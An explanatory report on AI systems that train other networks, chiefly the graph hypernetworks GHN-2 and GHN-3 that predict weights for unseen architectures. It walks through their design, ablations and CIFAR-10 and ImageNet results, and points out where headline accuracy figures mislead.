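# Can AI systems be trained to train other AI systems? What weight prediction for unseen architectures shows

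## What does it mean for one AI system to train another?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training finds useful values for these numbers. In nearly all of machine learning, people have designed the training process by hand, using a fixed rule that adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network makes few errors. Some researchers have tried to give part of this work to another neural network. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and by 2018 some networks could take the design of a network that was not part of their own training and produce a full set of weights for it. Language models that write and run training code came later.

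In this report, one AI system trains another when its output replaces something a person would otherwise have designed or done to get the second system's weights. A model that labels photographs or grades answers for someone else's training run does not count, because it supplies an input to the training method without changing the method.

### Weights, architecture and gradient descent

A simple network might sort photographs into day and night. Its input is a single number *x*, the photograph's average brightness, from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The network multiplies *x* by one weight, *w*, and labels the photograph "day" if the result is positive and "night" if it is negative. The form of this calculation is the network's architecture. A different architecture might measure the top and bottom halves of the photograph separately, multiply each measurement by its own weight, and add the results.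 The architecture determines how many weights there are and what each one does, but not their values.

The weights a network has when training begins are its initialisation, and they are usually random. Say *w* starts at −0.5. A daytime photograph with brightness 0.8 then gives −0.4, which is the wrong answer. A loss function turns the size of the mistake into a number. Here it can be the squared distance between the output and a target of 1 for day or −1 for night, so the loss is 1.4² = 1.96. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if *w* moved slightly. In this case the slope is −2.24, meaning that the loss falls as *w* rises, and the rule for changing the weight is

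new *w* = old *w* − *α* × slope

where *α* is a step size that a person chooses. With *α* = 0.5 the weight becomes 0.62, the output becomes roughly 0.5 (on the correct side of zero) and the loss drops to 0.25. A second step takes *w* to 1.02 and the loss to 0.03.

Real training works the same way on a much larger scale. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 24 million weights, and each step computes a slope for each weight from a small random batch of examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD). In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) define the task as finding, for a given architecture *a*, the weights *w* that minimise the sum of *L*( *f*(*x*; *a*, *w*), *y* ) over all labelled examples (*x*, *y*), where *f* is the network's output and *L* the loss. They point out that the usual methods train each new architecture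 from scratch, without using the networks trained before it. Avoiding that waste is the main practical reason for training an AI system to train others.

People lower the loss on the training photographs to get a network that works on photographs it did not train on. To check this, they hold some photographs back and measure the share it gets right, called the test accuracy.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

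Much of the evidence on predicted weights comes from two collections of labelled images, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images are divided equally among ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks, so random guessing scores 10%. Zhang, Ren and Urtasun (2018), in *Graph HyperNetworks for Neural Architecture Search*, trained ten randomly chosen architectures in the ordinary way until they stopped improving, and got an average accuracy of 94.6%. An accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 is therefore far above chance but far below what an ordinary design reaches with normal training.

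ImageNet is much harder. The full collection has over 14 million images, but research papers generally use the subset from a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Each image has one correct label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, therefore let a program submit a list of categories for each image and scored the list on its best match. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the program's five best guesses; top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. Random guessing would score 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5. Even a good network can score very differently on the two measures: one strong design in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues scored 74.0% top-1 and 91.6% top-5.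 An ImageNet figure for predicted weights is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses. On the top-5 measure, a trained human has an error rate of about 5%, and the winning network of 2015 had an error rate of 3.57%.

### Three things an AI system can supply

In the day-and-night example, a person supplied the recipe, the photographs, the update rule and the step size. An AI system could take over at three points.

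One AI system could supply another's finished weights. Given the recipe, it would output something like *w* = 1.02. A network that does this is called a hypernetwork, and the network that receives the weights is its target. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from ordinary training by what the learning procedure adjusts. Ordinary training adjusts the target's weights directly, whereas training with a hypernetwork adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights, and the hypernetwork then generates the target's. If the hypernetwork also takes the architecture as an input, it can produce weights for many targets, each in one pass and without any gradient descent on the target. It doesn't use the photographs at that point. They were used earlier to train the hypernetwork, which is why a predictor of the kind Knyazev and colleagues built is tied to one dataset.

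Whether this counts as "training" is open to question, since the target does not improve over time. Zhang and colleagues call it amortisation, meaning that the hypernetwork's developers do the search once, up front, and spread that computation over all the later targets. It does the same job as training by a different method, and should be judged by whether the weights work.

Alternatively the AI system could supply the rule for each update. In the example it would receive the slope, −2.24, and return a change to *w*, which need not be the +1.12 that the hand-written rule gave. This is a learned optimiser. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the rule above with

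new *w* = old *w* + *g*(slope; *φ*)

where *g* is a small neural network and *φ* its weights. Their version had two layers of 20 units and treated each weight of the target separately, with a memory of the slopes it had received for that weight before. The target still needs data, and it still needs a slope at every step. Only the response to the slope is new.

The AI system could also supply the whole procedure. A training agent is a language model with access to a computer that writes the program, gathers and cleans the photographs, picks the architecture and the step size, starts the run, looks at the results and tries again. Like a human engineer, it normally uses standard gradient descent to set the weights. So it takes over more of the human work than the other approaches do, but usually changes the underlying mathematics the least.

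### Trained to train, or able to

These systems also differ in how they acquired the ability, which bears more directly on whether AI systems can be *trained* to train others. A system is trained to train others when its own training objective is the performance of the networks it produces.

Hypernetworks that predict weights for many architectures meet this definition exactly. Knyazev and colleagues train theirs by finding the hypernetwork weights *θ* that minimise the sum of

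*L*( *f*(*x*; *a*, *H*(*a*; *θ*)), *y* )

over all training images and over a large set of architectures *a*. This is the ordinary training objective with one substitution: where the target's weights *w* stood, there is now *H*(*a*; *θ*), the hypernetwork's output for that architecture. If the target misclassifies a photograph, the correction passes back through the target and lands on the hypernetwork. Nobody has to show it examples of good weights. Knyazev and colleagues considered that more obvious approach, a training set of architectures paired with their finished weights, and rejected it because it might call for thousands of trained networks at up to several days of computing each.

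Learned optimisers meet the definition too. Andrychowicz and colleagues train an update rule to minimise the target network's loss, summed over the steps of its training and averaged over many training problems. An update rule therefore scores well if the networks it trains improve quickly.

Most AI agents that train other models were not specifically trained to do so. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to do well on a broad range of tasks, and it learns to train other models as it learns to program and read technical papers. If a developer rewarded a language model for the test accuracy of the models it trained, that language model would be trained to train in the full sense, even if its work looked the same. The distinction depends on how a system acquired the skill, so observing the system at work can't show whether it was trained to train.

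Whether a system was trained specifically to train others or acquired the skill as a by-product still matters in practice. In the first case, the training objective specifies the architectures, dataset and loss the system should handle, so anyone can check how far a new target falls outside them. An agent whose skill is a by-product has no such specification, so its range has to be determined by testing from the start.

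Hypernetworks and learned optimisers are themselves nearly always trained by ordinary, hand-designed gradient descent. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their learned update rule with Adam, a popular hand-written variant, and chose its step size by random search. The exceptions also depend on human design. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, describe forerunners that used artificial evolution, which tries variations and keeps the better ones. They judge that most of the reported results were small in scale, perhaps because the methods were slow and needed hand-tuned shortcuts. A hypernetwork could be trained with a learned optimiser, but that would move the hand-designed rule up a level, to whatever trained the optimiser. Hypernetworks and learned optimisers therefore replace some or all of the standard procedure for the target network, but still rely on it to train the trainer.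 When the trainer is a language-model agent, both the agent and the target network are usually trained with the standard procedure.

### From fast weights to graph hypernetworks

*Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) described a pair of networks in which the first learns to make rapid changes to the weights of the second, so that the second can act as a short-term memory. In an experiment from a companion paper, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991), the first network controlled only three weights, enough for the second to report in which of three slots a car was parked. In 2016, Ha and colleagues applied the idea to modern networks, training the hypernetwork, which generates the weights, together with its target by gradient descent. In one of their tests, a hypernetwork with 4,240 weights generated 12,544 weights for a network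 that recognises handwritten digits, which scored 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for conventional training. But this hypernetwork served a single fixed architecture, so it was closer to a compact description of one network than to a trainer of others. *SMASH* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) instead gave the hypernetwork a coded description of the architecture as input, but the hypernetwork generated only some of the target's weights, and the rest were trained in the ordinary way. A year later, Zhang, Ren and Urtasun represented the architecture as a computational graph, with operations as nodes and the flow of data as edges, and their graph hypernetwork generated all of the weights.

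These last two systems were built for architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, and not to produce networks anyone would use. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) names SMASH as the first work to use a hypernetwork for this purpose. The hypernetwork gives each candidate provisional weights, a quick test ranks the candidates, and the best one is then trained from scratch in the usual way. This can save a great deal of computing. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one well-known earlier search took 1,800 days of computing on a single graphics processor and found a design that reached 97.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own search took 0.84 days and found designs that averaged 97.16%.

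Generated weights can be too poor to use and still be good enough for ranking, as long as they put architectures in the same order as normal training would. Brock and colleagues acknowledged that their generated weights were worse than normally trained ones. To check the ranking on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, they fully trained 50 of the architectures they had scored, and the results correlated with the scores. The correlation seemed to break down with a much smaller hypernetwork, and they warned against treating the first result as more than a single data point. Another of their tests bears on whether such a network responds to the architecture or has merely found one set of weights that suits everything. They gave the hypernetwork corrupted descriptions of the target architectures, and the targets consistently performed best with weights generated from the correct description.

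By 2018 there was some evidence that a network could learn a usable mapping from designs to weights, but hardly any that the weights themselves were useful. Knyazev and colleagues tried to produce weights that would be useful in themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Build AI That Builds AI*, Ren, one of the three inventors of the graph hypernetwork, praised their paper for pursuing strong absolute performance, which his own group had not needed.

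## How does a network predict weights for an architecture it has never seen?

A new architecture can consist of familiar parts. Most image networks combine the same few operations, so a predictor that has learned which weights suit each operation, and how the surrounding operations change them, can predict weights for a new arrangement part by part. GHN-2, the graph hypernetwork that Knyazev and colleagues built in 2021, works this way. It gives every operation in the target's computational graph a short list of numbers, adjusts each list according to the operations around it, and turns the adjusted list into weights. The same small networks do this for every operation in every architecture, so the target can have twenty operations or a thousand. The earliest hypernetworks, as *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) points out, needed retraining for each new network.

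### The architecture as a graph

The most common operation is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. An image can have several sheets of values, called channels (a colour photograph has red, green and blue channels). A convolution has a separate grid for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 grids has 512×512×3×3 weights.

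GHN-2's graphs use 15 types of operation. Knyazev and colleagues report that convolutions make up 36.3% of the nodes in their training set. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to a standard average and spread, accounts for 25.5%, additions for 11.1%, and biases (weights that the network adds to values instead of multiplying by them) for 6.5%. The other eleven types are rarer. They include special forms of convolution, pooling (which shrinks an image by averaging or taking maxima), and self-attention (the central operation of transformer networks), which accounts for 1.2%. The graph's edges show which operations feed into which. ResNet-50, for example, becomes a graph of 161 nodes.

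Each node starts with a list of 32 numbers, made by adding a list that represents the type of operation to one that represents the shape of its weights. The shape list has eight numbers each for height, width, input channels and output channels. The numbers in both lists are part of *θ*, the hypernetwork's own weights, so training adjusts them too. A table covers 392 channel counts between 1 and 8,192, and a count missing from the table gets the numbers of the nearest count listed. The 2018 graph hypernetwork of Zhang and colleagues had no channel information, so it could not distinguish a 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels from one with 512.

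### Passing messages along the graph

Two convolutions of the same shape start with identical lists, even if one is near the input and the other near the output. To separate them, GHN-2 goes through the nodes in the order in which data would flow through the target. At each node *v* it computes

*m*ᵥ = sum of MLP(*h*ᵤ) over all nodes *u* that feed *v*

new *h*ᵥ = GRU(*h*ᵥ, *m*ᵥ)

where *h*ᵤ is the list belonging to node *u* and MLP is a small two-layer network. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is another small network that blends the old list with the incoming message in learned proportions. After the last node the hypernetwork goes through the graph again in reverse, this time collecting messages from the nodes that *v* feeds. The list for an early convolution then carries information about what comes after it as well as before it.

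Zhang and colleagues modeled this order on how errors travel through a network in ordinary training. The usual alternative updates all nodes at once, so information moves only one link per round. Crossing a chain of 161 operations would then take about 161 rounds of 161 messages each, or roughly 26,000 messages, while a sweep forward and back needs a few hundred.

The details of the sweep mattered little. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a simplified GHN-2, Knyazev and colleagues got an average accuracy of 54.3% with one sweep in each direction, 53.9% without the reverse sweep, and 54.4% with five rounds instead of one. Removing message passing altogether, so that each node was processed on its own, lowered accuracy from the full GHN-2's 66.9% to 42.2%. Without messages, any two operations of the same type and shape get the same weights, wherever they are in the network.

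Random guessing scores 10%, so the 42.2% suggests that a good part of the predictor's success must come from typical weights for each kind of layer. The graph adjusts those weights for context, which takes very little of the hypernetwork. The ImageNet version of GHN-2 has 2,319,752 weights. Based on the layer sizes in the published code, only 8,544 of them are in the message-passing networks, while about 93% are in the part that produces the target's weights.

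### From 32 numbers to a layer of weights

The decoder turns each node's 32 numbers into weights. It first expands them to 32,768 numbers, arranged as 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. Two further layers work on each grid position separately and turn its 128 numbers into 4,096, which the decoder rearranges as 64×64. The result is a block of 64×64×16×16 numbers, which holds a 16×16 grid of weights for each pairing of 64 input channels with 64 output channels. The CIFAR-10 version makes 11×11 grids instead. Separate small output layers handle normalisation and the final classification step.

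The block has a fixed size but layers vary, so GHN-2 slices out the piece it needs for a smaller layer and makes copies for a larger one. The layer described above, with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 grids, needs 512×512×3×3 = 2,359,296 weights. Cutting the block's 16×16 grids down to 3×3 leaves 64×64×3×3 = 36,864 values, which GHN-2 repeats eight times along the input channels and eight times along the output channels. The layer therefore has at most 36,864 distinct weights, each used 64 times. Output channels 10 and 74, for instance, have the same weights and compute the same thing, which restricts what a wide layer can do.

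Knyazev and colleagues accepted this restriction to save memory. A decoder built on the 2018 plan, with a separate output for every weight of the largest layer, would have had 4.1 billion weights. Their compact decoder without copying would have had 135 million. Neither fitted into the memory of their graphics processors, so they did not directly compare GHN-2 with and without copying. They tested a 32-million-weight version with copying and a larger decoder. It scored 53.1%, while the 1.6-million-weight version scored 54.3% under the same conditions, which suggests that a bigger decoder alone would not have helped.

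### Training the predictor without trained examples

Knyazev and colleagues find good values for *θ* by minimising the objective from the previous section: the loss *L*( *f*(*x*; *a*, *H*(*a*; *θ*)), *y* ), summed over the labelled images and the training architectures. Every step from *θ* to this loss is ordinary arithmetic with a computable slope, so the chain rule of calculus applies. Zhang and colleagues write it as

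slope of *L* in *θ* = (slope of *L* in *w*) × (slope of *w* in *θ*)

The first factor is the slope that ordinary training uses to change *w*, the target's weights. The second factor converts that slope into a change to *θ*, the hypernetwork's own weights, so training needs no already-trained networks as examples. After each change, the hypernetwork discards the old predicted weights and predicts new ones for the next batch.

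A toy version fits on a page. The day-and-night network multiplied a photograph's brightness *x* by a weight *w*. Suppose there is a family of such networks that also multiply the result by a fixed number *m*, so that the output is *m* × *w* × *x*. The number *m* is the architecture. Let the hypernetwork be

*w* = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ × *m*

and train it on two architectures, *m* = 1 and *m* = 2, with a single daytime photograph (*x* = 0.8, target output 1). With *θ*₁ = −0.5 and *θ*₂ = 0, both networks get *w* = −0.5. The slope of the loss in *w* is −2.24 for *m* = 1 and −5.76 for *m* = 2. For *θ*₁ these slopes carry over unchanged and average −4.00. For *θ*₂ the chain rule multiplies each by its *m*, and the average is −6.88. A step of size 0.1 gives *θ*₁ = −0.1 and *θ*₂ = 0.688, and the average loss falls from 2.60 to 0.68.

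Repeated steps settle at *θ*₁ = 1.875 and *θ*₂ = −0.625. The hypernetwork now outputs 1.25 for *m* = 1 and 0.625 for *m* = 2, which makes both networks answer exactly 1, although nobody supplied those weights. For an unseen architecture, *m* = 1.5, it outputs 0.9375, and the network's answer is 1.125, slightly off but clearly "day". For *m* = 3 it outputs 0, and the network can't classify anything. The ideal weight, 1/(0.8*m*), follows a curve, and the hypernetwork has fitted a straight line through two points on it. The line is close to the curve between those points and gets farther from it outside them. GHN-2 fits a far more flexible function to far more architectures, but it too depends on the new architecture being similar to those in its training set.

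In the real training run, each update on CIFAR-10 uses 64 images and eight architectures. Over 300 passes through the images, that makes about 1.7 million draws from a set of a million architectures. The average architecture comes up less than twice, with 64 images each time, which is nothing like a normal training run. The learning accumulates in *θ*, which all the architectures share.

### No images at prediction time

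GHN-2 takes no images as input when it predicts weights, as the expression *H*(*a*; *θ*) shows. All its information about what cats and frogs look like is already in *θ*, and the same architecture always gets the same weights. Knyazev and colleagues therefore trained separate predictors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They list the need for a new predictor for each dataset as one of the method's main limitations, since gradient descent works on a new dataset without one.

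The target network may still need some images before it works properly. During ordinary training, batch normalisation keeps running averages of the values in each channel. Gradient descent does not set these averages, and GHN-2 does not predict them. Knyazev and colleagues computed the statistics from each batch of 64 test images in most of their tests. When they instead passed 200 batches of training images through each target network first, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.9% to 71.7%. This took less than ten seconds per network and used no labels or gradients.

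### A million generated architectures

People have not designed enough different networks to train a predictor of this kind, so Knyazev and colleagues generated them. Their collection, DeepNets-1M, extends the design rules of DARTS, an earlier system for architecture search. A program picks a network's first and last layers, lays out two kinds of repeating block, called cells, and fills the cells with randomly chosen operations. DARTS could not express several standard designs, so the extended rules add ordinary full convolutions and operations from transformers, and they allow networks without batch normalisation. The generated architectures have between 4 and 18 cells and between 21 and 827 nodes.

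Limited memory also kept the training networks small. The program narrowed any architecture with more than about 3 million weights by giving it fewer channels. The test networks have no such cap, and most of the test sets differ from the training set in further ways, which Knyazev and colleagues list as follows:

| Set | Architectures | Difference from the training set | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
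| Training | 1,000,000 | none | 0.01–3.1 |
| In-distribution test | 500 | same rules, no size cap | 2.5–35 |
| Wide | 100 | 128–1,216 initial channels (training: 16–128) | 39–101 |
| Deep | 100 | 10–36 cells (training: 4–18) | 2.5–15.3 |
| Dense | 100 | more operations and connections per cell | 2.5–8.8 |
| BN-free | 100 | no batch normalisation (absent from 3.5% of training architectures) | 2.5–7.7 |
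| ResNet/ViT | 2 | standard designs by people | 23.5 and 1.0 |

The last five rows are the out-of-distribution sets. "In-distribution" refers to the rules that generated the networks, not their size, and most in-distribution networks are larger than any the predictor trained on. ResNet-50 contains narrow connecting layers, called bottlenecks, that large training networks never had. The vision transformer (ViT) has no batch normalisation and only one convolution, the two most common operations in the training set.

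Every test network in DeepNets-1M, however unusual, uses the same 15 types of operation. The networks are "unseen" only in how those operations are arranged and sized, so the dataset doesn't test whether a predictor can handle new types of operation.

GHN-2 did almost as well on the in-distribution test with 1,000 training architectures as with the full million, reaching 65.1% accuracy instead of 66.9%. With only 100, accuracy fell to 47.1%. The larger collection helped more on unfamiliar designs. On the BN-free set, accuracy rose from 27.6% with 1,000 architectures to 36.8% with a million.

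### Three repairs to the first graph hypernetwork

GHN-2 differs from GHN-1 in three main ways, each a response to a specific failure. Knyazev and colleagues measured how much each one helps by ablation, which means removing one component, retraining the predictor and comparing the results. They rebuilt GHN-1 themselves because the code for the 2018 system was not available. They also added the compact decoder, the copying and the shape information described above so that their GHN-1 could handle larger networks.

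One failure concerned the size of the predicted weights. A convolution with 512 input channels and 3×3 grids adds up 4,608 products for each output value, while one with 16 input channels and 1×1 grids adds up 16. If the weights in both layers are about equally large, the wider layer's outputs come out some 17 times larger, provided the products vary independently. Over dozens of layers such differences multiply until the values explode or shrink to nothing. Random initialisation avoids this by scaling the weights to the layer, and GHN-2 applies the same correction to its predictions:

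*w* = raw prediction × √( *β* / (input channels × height × width) )

where *β* is a constant. For biases and the weights of normalisation layers it uses functions that keep the values within a fixed range. Knyazev and colleagues checked the effect by passing test images through a ResNet-50 with predicted weights. With weights from a fully trained GHN-1, the values inside the network exploded. With GHN-2 they started at the level that standard random initialisation gives, and they stayed under control. Without the correction GHN-2's accuracy drops from 66.9% to 62.6%, and the damage is worst where one would expect it. On the BN-free networks, which have no batch normalisation to rescale the values, accuracy falls from 36.8% to 14.4%, and on the wide networks from 64.0% to 52.3%.

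Message passing had a weakness of its own. Computational graphs are mostly long chains. In the training set, the shortest path between two nodes is 14.5 links on average, and at every link the GRU blends the message with something else, so little of it may be left at the far end. GHN-2 adds virtual edges, which are direct connections between nodes up to 50 links apart. The message then becomes

*m*ᵥ = sum of MLP(*h*ᵤ) over direct neighbours + sum of (1/*s*) × MLP′(*h*ᵤ) over virtual neighbours

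where *s* is the number of links between *u* and *v*, and MLP′ is a second small network. A node ten links away counts a tenth as much as it would at full strength. Without virtual edges accuracy is 61.5%. They do not help everywhere, though: on the BN-free networks GHN-2 did better without them, at 40.8% compared with 36.8%.

Removing the simplest component, which Knyazev and colleagues call meta-batching, lowers accuracy the most. GHN-1 updates *θ* after trying a single architecture, and the best change for one architecture can be a poor one for the next. With meta-batching, GHN-2 tries eight architectures on the same images and averages their slopes, which reduced the standard deviation of the slope's overall size from 145 to 18. Training with one architecture at a time was so unstable that numbers often overflowed, and the program had to skip that architecture and draw another. Final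 accuracy without meta-batching was 54.3%.

Using eight architectures per update also means using eight times as many in total, so Knyazev and colleagues ran the single-architecture version eight times longer, and it reached 62.4%. They conclude that the extra architectures are not the main reason for the difference, but the longer run recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy (8.1 of 12.6 points), which suggests that the extra architectures are the main reason. Averaging seems to help somewhat beyond that, and it is faster because the eight architectures can run in parallel.

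The full set of CIFAR-10 results, in average accuracy, is:

| Version | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GHN-2 in full | 66.9% | 56.8% |
| Without scaling of predicted weights | 62.6% | 47.1% |
| Without virtual edges | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| One architecture per update | 54.3% | 47.5% |
| One per update, eight times longer | 62.4% | 51.9% |
| Without the graph | 42.2% | 32.2% |
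| GHN-1 | 51.4% | 39.2% |

The losses from removing each addition separately sum to 22.3 points, but GHN-2 scores only 15.5 points higher than GHN-1, so the additions' effects depend on each other. For example, virtual edges add 5.4 points in the full system but 2.6 when the predictor trains on one architecture at a time, perhaps because noisy updates make it harder to learn from the extra information.

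### GHN-3: faster reading of the graph, and far more weights

The ImageNet version of GHN-2 took about 50 days to train on four graphics processors, largely because message passing handles the nodes one after another, and graphics processors are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien, 2023) removed this bottleneck with GHN-3, which replaces the node-by-node message passing with graph transformer layers. GHN-3 keeps the objective, the million training architectures and the general form of the decoder.

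In such a layer every node draws on every other node at the same time. Its new list is based on a weighted average over all the nodes, and the share that node *j* has in the average for node *i* depends on a score:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*h*ᵢ*W*_Q) · (*h*ⱼ*W*_K) / √*d* + *φ*( *e*(*i*, *j*), *e*(*j*, *i*) )

The first term compares the contents of the two lists using learned matrices *W*_Q and *W*_K, where *d* is the length of a list. The second term adds the structure of the graph, without which the layer would treat the architecture as an unordered collection of operations. In this term, *e*(*i*, *j*) is a learned quantity that depends on the length of the shortest path from *i* to *j*, *e*(*j*, *i*) is the corresponding quantity for the path from *j* to *i*, and *φ* is a small network that combines them. The layer lets distant nodes influence each other in a single step, which was the role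 of virtual edges in GHN-2.

The graph matters as much for GHN-3 as it did before. The smallest standard GHN-3 predicts ImageNet weights that average 17.5% top-1 accuracy over the 900 generated test networks. That average fell to 13.3% when Knyazev and colleagues removed the path information, and to 9.3% when they also removed two other cues about a node's place in the graph.

GHN-3 also has a new term in its training loss. Scaling had stopped GHN-2's values from exploding, but the predicted weights still tended to produce a wider spread of values inside the target than trained weights do, and this can make later training of the target difficult. GHN-3 therefore minimises

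*L* + *γ* × (sum over layers of the length of *w*)

where *L* is the usual classification loss and the length of *w* is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The constant *γ* is 0.00003, so the penalty is light. To test it, the team predicted weights for ten standard architectures with the smallest GHN-3 and then trained each target for one pass through ImageNet. Average accuracy was 23.9% with the penalty and 19.9% without it. A penalty on the squared weights gave 22.5%. The ten networks varied a good deal, especially without the penalty, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

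The largest change by far is in scale. GHN-2 has 2.3 million weights and uses 32 numbers per node. The GHN-3 models range from 6.9 million to 654.4 million weights, and the largest has 24 transformer layers and uses 384 numbers per node. The best version also averages over 16 architectures per update instead of eight. Despite its size, it took 7.1 days to train on eight newer processors.

The team also trained a GHN-3 of about the same size as GHN-2 and retrained GHN-2 with the newer settings, which separates the effect of the transformer layers from that of scale. The two scored nearly the same over the 900 test networks, at 12.8% and 12.7%, but the transformer version trained in 3.2 days and GHN-2 in 11.6. At about 35 million weights, the transformer version scored 22.4% and GHN-2 scored 20.1%. The largest GHN-3 reached 27.3%. At small sizes, the new layers shortened training without improving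 the predictions, and most of the improvement came from the larger models that faster training made practical.

A larger hypernetwork also needs less copying. The decoder's block grows with the length of the node lists, and in the largest GHN-3 it measures 384×384×16×16. For the layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the 3×3 slice of this block holds 1,327,104 values, so more than half of the layer's 2,359,296 weights can be distinct, compared with 1 in 64 in GHN-2.

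GHN-3 is still restricted to familiar operations. Some recent architectures, such as ConvNeXt, contain a type of layer that DeepNets-1M lacks. GHN-3 predicts no weights for those layers, so the team gave them standard initial weights. A predictor that describes its target networks differently might avoid this restriction, and *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) presents a single generator for different kinds of models and tasks.

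## How good are predicted weights, as they stand and as a starting point?

Predicted weights can be used as they are or as a starting point for gradient descent. Without further training, the weights from GHN-2 and GHN-3 perform far worse than trained ones, and most standard architectures do no better than chance with them on ImageNet. As a starting point, GHN-3's weights speed up early training considerably, but little of the advantage remains by the end of a full training run.

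### CIFAR-10 without further training

Knyazev and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 test networks from random weights, so GHN-2's results can be read in terms of ordinary training. One pass through the training images takes about 500 steps of gradient descent. The figures are average test accuracies:

| Test networks | GHN-2, no training | 1 pass | 5 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
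| In-distribution | 66.9% | 46.1% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
| Wide | 64.0% | 47.2% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| Deep | 60.5% | 34.2% | 56.7% | 84.5% |
| Dense | 65.8% | 45.3% | 67.8% | 87.3% |
| BN-free | 36.8% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 61.8% | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 11.4% | 34.5% | 52.5% | 75.7% |

On the in-distribution networks, predicted weights perform as well as weights trained for almost five passes through the data, or 2,500 steps. The equivalent is more than five passes for the deep networks and for those without batch normalisation, which learn slowly from random weights. The best single network with predicted weights reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the best one trained for 50 passes.

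ResNet-50 is the best-known case because it features in the paper's abstract, which reports that GHN-2 predicts all 24 million of its weights and that the resulting network reaches 60% accuracy. *Starting Positions Matter*, by Yun and Wong, says this saves thousands of training steps. That is roughly right for the average generated network but wrong for ResNet-50. Trained without predicted weights, ResNet-50 did slightly better than 60% after a single pass through the training data, which is about 500 steps and takes little more than a minute on one graphics processor. The vision transformer with predicted weights scores barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

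GHN-2's scores also depend on batch normalisation. Knyazev and colleagues took its statistics from each batch of 64 test images, so a network's answer for one photograph depends on the other 63. This choice did not inflate GHN-2's scores, though. With statistics from training images, its networks averaged 71.7%, which is above the five-pass figure.

### ImageNet, and which accuracy the figures measure

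On ImageNet, in-distribution networks with weights predicted by GHN-2 averaged 27.2% top-5 accuracy, and the best reached 48.3%. With ordinary training instead, the same architectures averaged 25.6% after 5,000 steps (half a pass through the data) and 37.7% after a full pass. Knyazev and colleagues stopped there because of the compute required, so there is no fully trained average to compare with the 27.2%.

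For the two standard designs, there are estimates of accuracy after full training. ResNet-50 scored 5.3% top-5 with GHN-2's weights, slightly below the 6.9% it scored with GHN-1's, and 92.9% after 100 passes through the training data. The vision transformer scored 4.4% with GHN-2's weights and 72.2% after full training. GHN-2's weights for ResNet-50 are therefore close to useless on the harder dataset, although they scored 60% on the easier one.

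Quanta Magazine reported the 27.2% right after the CIFAR-10 results without saying that it was a top-5 score, so a reader would naturally take it for the same kind of number as the 66.9%. Knyazev and colleagues retested the released GHN-2 for their work on GHN-3, this time measuring top-1 accuracy. The same 500 networks averaged 12.1% on ImageNet, which is the figure to compare with 66.9% on CIFAR-10.

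GHN-3 did much better on generated networks. Its largest version averaged 27.3% top-1 accuracy across all 900, compared with 10.3% for GHN-2 and 15.1% for one pass of ordinary training. On the ten networks where it did best, it reached 47.1%. So for designs like those it trained on, GHN-3 takes about a second to predict weights that score higher on average than weights trained for one full pass through 1.28 million images.

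Designs that people use are a harder test. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, offers 74 image networks with trained ImageNet weights. With weights predicted by GHN-3 instead, their accuracy averaged 1.7%. Nearly all of that comes from six networks that scored between 10% and 23%, five of them close relatives of ResNet-50. The other 68 averaged about 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. ResNet-50 rose from 1.1% with GHN-2 to 20.0% with GHN-3, which is about what one pass through the training data achieves.

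Knyazev and colleagues also report an average of 11.5% for GHN-3's ten best PyTorch networks, in the same table as an average of 84.2% for full training. The 84.2% is for the ten networks that score highest after full training, and none of GHN-3's ten is among them. Based on the accuracies in the paper's list of all 74 networks, GHN-3's ten average 76.0% after full training, so the gap for the same networks is about 65 points, not 73.

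### Ranking designs with poor weights

Predicted weights that are too poor to use might still rank designs correctly, which was the original purpose of graph hypernetworks. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Knyazev and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 between the accuracy of the 74 PyTorch networks with GHN-3's weights and their accuracy after full training. Most of the networks were at chance with the predicted weights, so there was hardly an order to compare. Accuracy after one pass of ordinary training was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.07, while the best methods designed for ranking reached 0.34.

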